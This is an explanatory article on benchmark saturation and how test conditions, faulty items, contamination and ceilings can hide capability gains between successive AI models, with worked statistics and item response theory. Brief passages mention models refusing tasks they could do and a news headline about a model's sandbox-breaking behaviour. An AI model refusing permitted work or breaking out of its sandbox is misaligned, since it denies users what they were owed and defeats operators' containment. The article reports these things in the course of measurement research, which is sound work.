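# Benchmark saturation and how test methods can hide capability gains between successive AI models

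## What a benchmark score is and how successive models are compared

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers and outside testers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. It becomes saturated when the best models all score near the top and testers can no longer use it to tell them apart. This causes the most trouble when a developer replaces one model with the next, because the two may get almost the same score even if the newer one can do much more. The way the developer runs the test (how many tries the model gets, which tools it can use, and how long it can work) can hide or reveal that difference.

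Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Anthropic's Claude models are a well-documented example, because the American company released them in quick succession in 2025 and 2026 and published a long test report with each release.

### Items, scoring rules and test conditions

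Each task or question in a benchmark is called an item, such as a multiple-choice physics question or a folder of faulty software with the instruction to repair it. The scoring rule determines which answers count as correct. It is an answer key for the physics question, and usually a set of automatic checks that the repaired program must pass for the software. The benchmark score is usually the share of items that the model solved. Engineers often use other terms. In its engineering guidance, Anthropic calls an item a task, each attempt a trial, and the scoring logic a grader. Anthropic runs several trials per task because a model's output varies from one run to the next.

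Everything else about a run is the test condition: the number of attempts, the tools, any hints, the time limit, the token budget, the safeguards that block certain requests, and the harness. The token budget is how much text the model may read and write, counted in word fragments. The harness is the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and memory during the test.

An invented item shows how much the condition contributes. A small library tracks its loans with a program that prints reminders for overdue books but crashes whenever a book has no due date. The model receives the code and must repair it. The repair counts only if it passes all twelve automatic checks, which the model cannot see. A tester runs this item many times and records the share of runs that the model passes.

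With one attempt and no help, the model passes 20% of runs. The tester then adds a hint, the name of the function where the crash begins, and the model passes 60%. Next, the tester allows ten attempts per run, each starting afresh, and counts the run as passed if any attempt succeeds. Without the hint, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the model passes about 89% of runs. With the hint, it fails about one run in ten thousand.

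| | No hint | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 20% | 60% |
| Ten attempts, one success is enough | 89% | 99.99% |

The model, the item and the scoring rule are the same in all four cells, so a score describes a model only under a particular test condition. Which score is useful depends on the purpose. For a librarian who will install the first repair the model returns, the 20% is the relevant score. A programmer who can let the model try all night, and who has good checks of her own, can expect something closer to the 89%.

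A table that compares two models can mislead readers if the models were tested under different conditions. Suppose a successor model passes 40% of runs with one attempt and no hint, twice the older model's rate under the same conditions. If the developer prints that 40% beside the 60% that the older model reached with the hint, the better model looks worse.

One such mixture appears in *Fugu vs GLM-5.2 vs Mythos*, Singh's article for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, which compares figures that three companies published for their own systems. For Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions from many disciplines, Anthropic and the Chinese company Z.ai gave scores with tools, while the Japanese company Sakana AI gave a score for text only. Sakana's entry was also software that sends each task to whichever of several models suits it best, rather than a single model. Although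 all three companies used the same benchmark, a reader could not tell from the scores which system was the strongest.

### Capability and score

A benchmark score records a model's result on one test, under one condition, on one set of items. Testers cannot observe capability (what a model can do) directly, so they use scores as evidence of it. A score can overstate or understate a model's capability.

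A model scores below its capability when it refuses a task it could do, when the harness lacks a tool the task requires, or when the scoring rule is too narrow. Anthropic describes a run in which the model failed the evaluation as written although it had found a better solution for the user. A model scores above its capability when the test items or their answers were in its training data, which is called contamination. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a chapter on contamination that covers several benchmarks. A model with web access may also look up an answer, so testers block certain pages during such runs.

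Even with sound questions and a fair scoring rule, a gap remains between a model's benchmark score and its capability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposes statistical models to estimate generalized accuracy, its term for how well an AI model would do on the wider population of questions from which the benchmark's items come. Executive Gov, a trade publication, notes in its account of the NIST work that this figure may differ from accuracy on the benchmark's own items and needs a separate calculation. Generalized accuracy is closer to capability than a raw score is, but it still depends on the test conditions, because the same model would have a higher generalized accuracy with ten attempts than with one.

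### Ceiling and floor

Two pupils sit the same arithmetic exam and both get 100%. One needed the whole hour and was unsure of the last three answers. The other finished in ten minutes and studies university algebra in the evenings. The exam has no question that only the second pupil can solve, so their marks cannot differ. A teacher who sees only the marks can conclude that both have learned the syllabus, but not that they are equally good at mathematics.

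A test's ceiling is the highest score it can give in practice, which is below 100% when some items are faulty. If the answer key is wrong for one question in twenty, a pupil who knows everything gets 95%, so the exam cannot separate the best pupils at that mark, just as a sound exam cannot separate pupils with perfect marks. The floor is the score that all candidates get when a test is too hard to separate them. If both pupils had sat a doctoral exam in topology, both would have scored zero, and the teacher would again have been unable to tell which was ahead. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the floor is about 25%, because guessing alone earns that much.

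How far a score is from either limit depends on the test conditions as well as the items. The library item is hard for the model with one attempt and no hint, but with ten attempts and the hint, its score on the item is practically at the ceiling.

Anthropic encountered a ceiling of this kind in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of whether the model, in a version without safeguards, could run an online influence campaign by itself. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the campaign's targets were simulated people.

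### System cards and the Claude models

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is nearly 200 pages long and covers topics including weapons-related knowledge, cybersecurity, how the model responds to harmful requests, and its scores on dozens of capability benchmarks. Anthropic publishes a card with every release and, on a separate schedule, a Risk Report that assesses all of its models at once. Anthropic ran most of the tests in the Opus 5 card itself, and outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute contributed some.

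The cards also show how easily test conditions can be misreported. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the stated condition of one test from a limit of one million tokens to an unlimited token budget. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it changed the effort setting (which governs how much work the model puts into an answer) listed for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark. It also replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on several figures. The changelogs list no changes to the scores, so early readers probably saw the right scores with the wrong test conditions.

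The table lists the releases that matter most for a comparison of successive Claude models. Anthropic released others in the same period.

| Model | Date | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | General |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | General |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | General |
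| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Fable general, Mythos restricted |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | General |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Fable general, Mythos restricted |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | General |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Fable general, Mythos restricted |

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models with the same version number are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic states this for the first pair in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, and for the latest pair in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the card for the 5.1 pair, Anthropic adds that the two share identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable has strict safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone may use it. Vetted organizations can apply to use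 Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

The difference lies in the test conditions, and it can be large. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic returns an answer from an older model instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A biology score for Fable with this fallback on is therefore partly a score for Opus 5. Turning the fallback off can also distort the score. In a footnote on Opus 5.5, Anthropic explains that one set of runs had no fallback and counted each safeguard intervention as a failure, so the score was lower than the model would achieve in practice. For the 5.1 pair, the company tested Mythos to measure underlying capability and Fable to measure what the public would get, and it marked which one it had used.

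The version numbers do not rank the models by strength. Opus 5 came out six weeks after Fable 5, but Anthropic judged it no more capable overall. "Predecessor" can therefore mean either the previous model in the same line, which for Opus 5 is Opus 4.8, or the strongest earlier model.

### Two reasons to compare a model with its predecessor

Developers compare their models with others in order to advertise them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model "a major step up from Opus 5". Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the new model with Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and two competitors' models in a long table of benchmarks. According to the small print, each model ran at its highest available effort, and the Claude models ran with safeguards on, except where marked otherwise. Anthropic marks several exceptions, including a coding benchmark on which the score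 for Google's Gemini comes from medium effort. On one cybersecurity benchmark, each company's score is based on its own set of tasks, so comparing companies on that row means comparing results on different tasks.

Developers also compare models to decide whether one has become dangerous. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments on catastrophic risk, Anthropic tests each model against thresholds. One threshold, CB-2, concerns new chemical and biological weapons, and a model crosses it if it can substitute for the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Another concerns the automation of AI research. If a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last Risk Report, the policy also requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of how the risks have changed.

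A developer benefits from showing a large difference between the new model and the old one in a launch announcement, but a small difference in a safety assessment, because a model that is no more dangerous than its predecessor can be released under the existing protections. Such a model may also need less testing. Anthropic says that for models that do not advance the frontier, it may omit laborious studies such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task.

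In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic describes the model as substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 "across the board" and concludes that it does not cross the CB-2 threshold. Both statements can be true because a model can improve a great deal and remain short of a threshold. The claim of progress compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, while the safety argument relies on a comparison with the stronger Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) likewise reports that Sonnet 5, a smaller model, improves substantially on Sonnet 4.6 but has much less cybersecurity ability than the current Opus models.

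A safety argument can conclude that a new model is below a capability threshold because the older model was below it and the new model is no more capable in the relevant field. A test on which both models score at the ceiling cannot support that second claim, because it could not have shown a difference. Anthropic based its CB-2 conclusion for Opus 5 on both automated scores and additional evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and sometimes slightly better.

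None of this proves that a developer skews its results, and some decisions go against the commercial interest. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, although its policy did not require this and withholding a model as too powerful also advertises it. Commercial interest could still influence where a developer sets its thresholds. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic weakened its policy by rewriting its threshold for new weapons. The earlier test was whether a model would significantly help threat actors, and the later one was whether it could replace scarce experts. On the wording alone the objection is sound, because a model could help a great deal without replacing an expert, so the same scores could lead to a different verdict under the new threshold.

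Developers also have no settled standard for which test conditions to use. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that closed in March 2026, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The guidance is intended for voluntary use. Developers therefore usually choose the test items, the conditions and the older model used for comparison, even though they have an interest in the outcome.

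## When a benchmark counts as saturated

Researchers and developers use "saturated" in three senses. Some call a benchmark saturated once models match human performance, others once scores come near the maximum, and others once the test no longer separates the best models. These definitions often give the same result, but several well-known benchmarks are saturated under one definition and not under another.

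### Three definitions and where they disagree

Testers who treat a benchmark as saturated once models reach human level can retire it far too early. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the non-profit research organization Epoch AI. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consulting firm Digital Applied, relays Epoch's finding that about forty strong undergraduates and experts averaged 19% on 23 problems from the main set. By June 2026 the best models scored about 87% on the main set. A tester who had dropped the benchmark when models reached the human average would have missed most of the improvement. The human average also depends on who takes the test, since most people would score close to zero.

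Defining saturation as a score near the maximum avoids the need for a human comparison, but it doesn't account for the size of the test. Suppose two models score 99% and 98% on 10,000 sound items. Both scores are near the maximum, but one model makes 100 mistakes and the other 200. The benchmark still separates them, because the gap is almost six times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between scores on a test of that length). The definition also fails when faulty items limit the highest achievable score to, say, 85%, because a model at 84% then seems to have plenty of room left.

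In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) start instead from whether a benchmark can still separate the best models. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest achievable in practice. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated.

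LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers update it regularly to limit contamination, illustrates the difference. In the study's data, its five best models all scored about 79%, within 1.09 percentage points of each other. LiveBench had stopped separating them, although a fifth of the points were still available. Such stagnation can end when a new type of model appears. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A tester should therefore keep a stagnated benchmark for the next generation of models, whereas a saturated one needs harder items. It is often hard to tell which case applies, as Akhtar and Reuel's team concede, because few benchmarks come with a good estimate of their noise or their ceiling.

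The same idea also applies to single items. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts an item as saturated if the k strongest reference models all answer it correctly. The authors varied k from three to eight and tested whether pairwise comparisons of models' transcripts on solved items could predict capability. The method's advantage shrank under stricter definitions, so the choice of k affected the size of their result.

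### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues compare benchmarks by scoring each one's loss of separation between models from 0 to 1. In one example, the test has 198 questions, and the best model scores 94.55% and the fifth-best 91.3%.

The authors first calculate the test's effective size, which they set at the square root of the number of items. For 198 questions, that is about 14. They use the square root because the benchmarks in their sample range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with raw counts the largest tests would almost always come out as unsaturated.

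The next step is to calculate the standard error of the gap between the first and fifth models' scores. With the scores written as fractions s1 and s5, the standard error is √([s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)] / effective size). Here it is √[(0.0515 + 0.0794) / 14.07], or 0.096. The normalized range R is the gap divided by this standard error, which is 0.0325 / 0.096, or about 0.34. The index is exp(−R²), or about 0.89. It falls from 1 toward 0 as the gap grows relative to the standard error.

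The study sorts the results into five categories: very low (below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high. The example falls under high, but the same scores would fall under low if the calculation used the number of questions, 198, instead of its square root.

| | Exponent 0.5 (default) | Exponent 1 (full size) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective size | 14.1 | 198 |
| Standard error of the gap | 9.6 points | 2.6 points |
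| Normalized range R | 0.34 | 1.26 |
| Saturation index | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Category | High | Low |

The models are the same in both columns. Moving the exponent from 0.5 to 1 multiplies R² by the square root of the number of items, which here is 14. Standard sampling theory uses the full number of items when they are independent, and the authors defend 0.5 only as a compromise between ignoring test size and letting it dominate. They report that using the full size hardly changed the ranking of the 60 benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 (18.3%) stayed in the same category and most moved to a neighboring one. Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, moves further, with its index falling from 0.92 with the default exponent to 0.14 with the full size.

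The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for declaring any one of them saturated. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has already adopted the default, applying the same formula and exponent to seven writing benchmarks.

A "low" saturation rating does not guarantee that a benchmark separates models either. The study treats two models as statistically indistinguishable if R is below 1.96, which corresponds to an index above about 0.02. The authors describe Humanity's Last Exam as strongly discriminating, but its R is 1.23 and its index is 0.22, so its first and fifth models are indistinguishable by the study's own criterion. When R is calculated with the full 2,500 items, it rises to 8.7 and the two models are far apart, so the default exponent seems to exaggerate the noise on large tests.

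The other weakness is that the formula has no term for closeness to the ceiling, although the definition requires it. The authors use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model always counts as being at the ceiling. LiveBench therefore gets an index of 0.99, in the category "very high saturation", with scores of 79%. The authors themselves call this case stagnation.

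The level of the scores affects the index, but in the wrong direction. Chance variation is largest for scores around 50%, so a gap of 3.25 points is smaller relative to chance variation there than near the top. If the two models in the example scored 51.6% and 48.4%, the index would rise from 0.89 to 0.97. The index measures how tightly the leading models cluster, so a reader has to check separately whether the models have run out of items to solve.

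### What the ICML study found across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring rules, usable leaderboards and sustained use, and added some to fill gaps, such as in languages other than English. This gave them 60 benchmarks. A team of 23 researchers recorded properties of each benchmark that might affect saturation. The study analyzes 14 of these properties, including age, number of items, languages, answer format, public access and known faults.

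Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high index, including 14 that were very high. The "nearly half" figure depends on the exponent and on which benchmarks were selected, so it cannot be generalized from these widely used tests to all benchmarks.

The authors then tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate faster. In several of the comparisons, one group of benchmarks may look more saturated only because it is older.

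| Expected to saturate faster | Groups | Result | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test sets | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference | Similar in both groups |
| English-only benchmarks | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only more saturated in the raw data | Confounded: averages of 48.9 and 32.9 months |
| Synthetic or hybrid items | Expert, crowdsourced, synthetic and other sources | Expert-curated less saturated at comparable ages; synthetic also low | Confounded: crowdsourced older, synthetic recent |
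| Closed answers, such as multiple choice | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference | In the study's confounded group, but the age difference was not significant |
| Older and more widely used benchmarks | All 60 | Higher average index with age; no significant link to use once age is considered | Age is part of the hypothesis |
| Templated items | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference | Similar in both groups |

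The effect of age is weaker than the study's summary suggests. Among benchmarks released within the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those older than 60 months, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression model that included all the properties. The authors suggest that developers repeatedly optimize their models against the same test until the scores converge, but they acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause. A simpler possible explanation is that older benchmarks have easier items because researchers wrote them for weaker models.

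Test size was the other consistent predictor, with larger benchmarks less saturated. Part of that result follows from the formula. If two benchmarks have identical scores, the one with more items gets a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index. Larger tests do give more precise scores, but the regression cannot show how much of the association comes from the formula alone.

The finding that private test sets offer no protection against saturation rests on only four benchmarks. A single benchmark changes the private group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. The authors reject the hypothesis outright, but the sample is too small to justify that. It is still plausible that secrecy has limited value, because a secret test also becomes too easy as models improve. The comparison of open-ended and closed answers is better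 supported, with about thirty benchmarks in each group and no significant difference in age between them. Asking a model to write out its answer, rather than pick one from a list, apparently did not keep a benchmark useful for longer.

The study also found more saturation among the 40 benchmarks with documented faults than among the 20 without. Those with documented faults averaged 51.5 months old and the others 30.9, so age may explain this too. People have also had more time to find errors in older tests.

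### Why the real ceiling is often below 100%

Audits of two coding benchmarks and FrontierMath show how far faulty items can lower a test's ceiling.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a description of the bug, and its fix must pass tests that it cannot see. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts screen each of 1,699 items from an earlier version. It audited the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flawed items.

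The auditors chose 138 items that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the items. In 35.5% of the items, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The other 5.1% of items with serious faults had different problems.

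The 59.4% applies only to items that were difficult for o3, and amounts to 82 items, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. A model that solved every other item and none of these would score 83.6%, so the leading score of 80.9% was within three points of a plausible ceiling. Under the near-maximum definition, with 100% as the maximum, the benchmark would have seemed far from saturated.

OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but it withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates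 that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Some of the broken tasks had the opposite fault, with tests so thin that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents named it in 4.1%. Such tasks create false gains by giving a model credit for unfinished work. The SWE-bench Verified audit was unlikely to find many of them, since it looked only at tasks that a model often failed.

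The best score on SWE-bench Pro is hard to reconcile with the audit. Leaving aside tasks with thin tests, the engineers counted about 180 that were unfair in some other way, such as having overly strict tests or misleading instructions. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 75.4%, but the leading score was 80.3%. The leading model must therefore have passed at least 36 of them, or 26 by the agents' count. It may have guessed the missing requirements or seen the original solutions in training, or the reviewers may have been too harsh. The share of broken tasks therefore gives only a rough estimate of the highest achievable score.

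In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems fixed and 12 removed, which means 42% of the original 350 had errors. Epoch AI had earlier reported in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. By May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

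A smaller correction in January shows how faulty items can hide progress, because two problems could distinguish newer models from older ones only after they were repaired. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes both problems, which belong to Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. One had a faulty grader, and regrading showed that GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 had solved it. The other had a faulty problem statement. When Epoch corrected it and reran it on every model that had scored above 10%, only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it.

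Digital Applied, citing Epoch, reports that scores rose for all models after the June correction and the rankings stayed similar. Errors in a benchmark can still hide how far apart models are, even when they don't change the ranking. If two models solve 90% and 60% of the valid problems, and 40% of all problems are impossible, they score 54% and 36% overall, which shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 18.

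Digital Applied also reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35% to 72.5%, and attributes most of the rise to the correction. This is arithmetically possible. A score of 35% means the model solved 17 of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private. Epoch removed seven Tier 4 problems and corrected twelve. If the model had failed all nineteen at first, solving six of the corrected ones would have raised its score to 23 of 41, or 56%, accounting for more than half of the rise. Solving all twelve would have raised it to 71%, slightly below the reported score, so differences between the two runs probably contributed as well.

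### Training on the test items

Saturation describes how close a group of scores are to one another and to the ceiling, whereas contamination concerns how a model got its score. A new test that no model has seen is saturated if it is too easy, and a contaminated test may still separate models widely if one of them has memorized the answers and another has not. Saturation and contamination often occur together because memorized answers push scores toward the ceiling. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, a study of three developers' models, names both better models and test items in the training data as causes of saturated results.

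*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) separates the effects of difficulty and exposure in a formula. An item's power to discriminate between models is φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and z is the item's exposure, meaning how predictable it has become through leaks or training aimed at the test. The first factor is large when the difficulty is close to the models' capability and small when the item is far too easy or too hard. The second falls to zero as exposure approaches 1, so an item of ideal difficulty with an exposure of 0.8 keeps only a fifth of its power. A developer can use harder items to restore the first factor or unseen items to restore the second, but may choose the wrong remedy without knowing which factor has fallen. One limitation is that z is the same for every model, so the formula leaves out cases where only one of two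 competing models has seen the item.

OpenAI looked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified after its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not mention. The model's written reasoning referred to that parameter and to the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers, for up to 15 turns per task, to see what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a fragment of the task description, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's text and solution from its ID alone.

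This is good evidence that all three had seen some of the items in training, but it does not show how many points they gained as a result. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it gives no figure for the effect, and the examples it published do not fully support its conclusion that higher scores "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark. The 31 suspicious tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which is about as much as the best score rose over the preceding six months, so even limited contamination could have produced a false difference between successive models.

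Keeping items private reduces this risk, but how much depends on who can see them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private items in the original Tier 4. Epoch holds back the other 20. If an OpenAI model scored much better on the 28 than on the 20, that would suggest it had trained on them. With so few problems, though, the gap would have to be around 30 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

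## Why equal scores near the ceiling do not show equal ability

Even a benchmark with sound items that no model has seen can mislead readers once scores come close to the top. Suppose an older and a newer model both score about 97% on a mathematics test of this kind. A reader might argue:

1. Both models score about 97%.
2. The test measures mathematical ability.
3. Therefore the two models are equal in mathematical ability.

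Equal scores are evidence of equal ability only to the extent that models of different ability would probably have scored differently. They would in the middle of a test's range, but near the ceiling a large difference in ability changes the score by only a few points, so equal scores there do not show that two models are equally able.

Two scores of 97% do not show whether the newer model is stronger or the two models are equally able, so a tester needs other evidence to settle the question.

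### How ability turns into a score

Item response theory is a statistical model that places test takers' abilities and items' difficulties on one scale. Educational researchers developed it for human exams. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model solves an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

The parameter a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the probability of solving it rises as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty solves the item half the time. With a = 1, raising ability to one unit above the difficulty increases that rate by 23 percentage points, to 73%, but going from three units above to four increases it by only three points, from 95% to 98%.

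In the same theory, an item's information, a²P(1 − P), measures how much one answer reveals about ability. It is largest when P is 50% and shrinks toward zero as P approaches 0% or 100%, because a tester learns little from an answer she could have predicted.

Suppose two models, with abilities 2 and 3, each take two tests. Every item has discrimination a = 1, but the items have difficulty −1 on one test and 2.5 on the other.

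| | Easy items (difficulty −1) | Matched items (difficulty 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, ability 2 | 95.3% | 37.8% |
| Expected score, ability 3 | 98.2% | 62.2% |
| Gap | 2.9 points | 24.5 points |
| Information per item, ability 2 | 0.045 | 0.235 |
| Information per item, ability 3 | 0.018 | 0.235 |
| Items needed per model to detect the gap | About 570 | About 60 |
| Chance that 100 items detect the gap | 22% | 95% |

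"Detect" here means 80% power at the 5% level. The test finds a statistically significant gap four times out of five when the gap exists, and gives a false alarm one time in twenty when it does not. The number of items per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] / (P₁ − P₂)²

The easy test needs about nine times as many items as the matched one, even though chance variation is smaller near the ceiling. The term in square brackets is about 7.5 times as large for the matched items (0.470 versus 0.063), but the squared gap in the denominator is 69 times as large. On a test of 100 easy items, the weaker model would tie with or beat the stronger one about one time in six.

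### Item response theory applied to language models

Popular benchmarks have often lacked items hard enough to match the best models. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted an extended version of item response theory to the answers of 12 language models on 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 had estimated abilities well above 3.0. With a discrimination of 1, a model solves an item two units below its ability 88% of the time, and its answer gives less than half the maximum information about that ability. Most items were even further below the top models.

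In the same study, a smaller set of better-chosen items ranked strong models in closer agreement with human preferences than the full set did. The reference ranking came from two public leaderboards based on those preferences. Leaving out the weak models left seven models, or 21 pairs. The full set put 13 pairs in the same order as the reference, a correlation of only 0.24, while the 1,000 most informative items put 20 in the same order, a correlation of 0.90. With so few models, the size of the improvement is uncertain, and human preference is only a rough stand-in for ability.

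Choosing items by discrimination alone failed because the strong models' scores did not vary at all. Those items separated weak models from strong ones very sharply, but they were too easy to separate the strong models from each other.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, observed a hidden gain during a model's training. They estimated item difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models, then gave each test model the items most informative at its current ability level. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the accuracy of the openly published model OLMo2-7B on 500 random items did not rise consistently over the last 30% of training, but its estimated ability on 500 selected items rose steadily to the end.

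Hofmann and colleagues changed both the scoring and the choice of items, and measured the effect of each change separately. Their measure was the rank correlation between training progress and score, averaged over six models and six benchmarks.

| | 10 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Selected items, estimated ability | 0.76 | 0.88 |

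With ten items, almost all of the improvement came from choosing suitable ones, but the new scoring contributed more with 500. The measure relies on the assumption that a model keeps improving as training continues, which is reasonable on average but not certain for every stage of every run.

The theory cannot distinguish models' abilities when a test has run out of suitable items. If two models solve every item, the best-fitting ability is infinite for both. The same problem arises with items that are too hard for the reference models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items which none of the 102 models solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, so a much stronger new model would soon reach items whose difficulties the fitted scale does not distinguish.

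Harder items do not always separate models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) examined MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects. College mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics were relatively difficult for the models but had the lowest average discrimination, which measures how well an item separates stronger models from weaker ones. When an item's discrimination is close to zero, its difficulty estimate also becomes unstable, because the calculation divides by the discrimination.

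Item response theory usually changes a ranking only partly. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to 29 models' answers on the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam and found a rank correlation of 0.86 between estimated ability and plain accuracy. Item difficulties ranged widely, from −2.06 to 5.67. These difficulties cannot be compared with those of Zhou and colleagues because each study sets its own zero and unit.

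### Standard errors and paired comparisons

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, so a model's score depends partly on luck. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a larger, unseen population and adapts standard methods of experimental statistics to language models. Miller works at Anthropic, and many of the recommendations developers now cite on this subject come from his paper.

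Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The standard error of a score s on n independent right-or-wrong questions is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is 1.7 points here, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 97%. Anthropic averaged five trials, which should make the interval somewhat narrower. Another model could score three points higher or lower on these questions and have the same ability.

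Repeated trials remove only part of the uncertainty in a score, because they average out the randomness in a model's answers but not the randomness in the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulties are spread evenly, asking each question four times halves the variance of the score, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

The formula also assumes that items are independent. If a test has ten questions about each passage, a model that misreads one passage may lose all ten points. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with 588 groups of questions, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. Bugs from the same software project could form similar groups in a coding benchmark.

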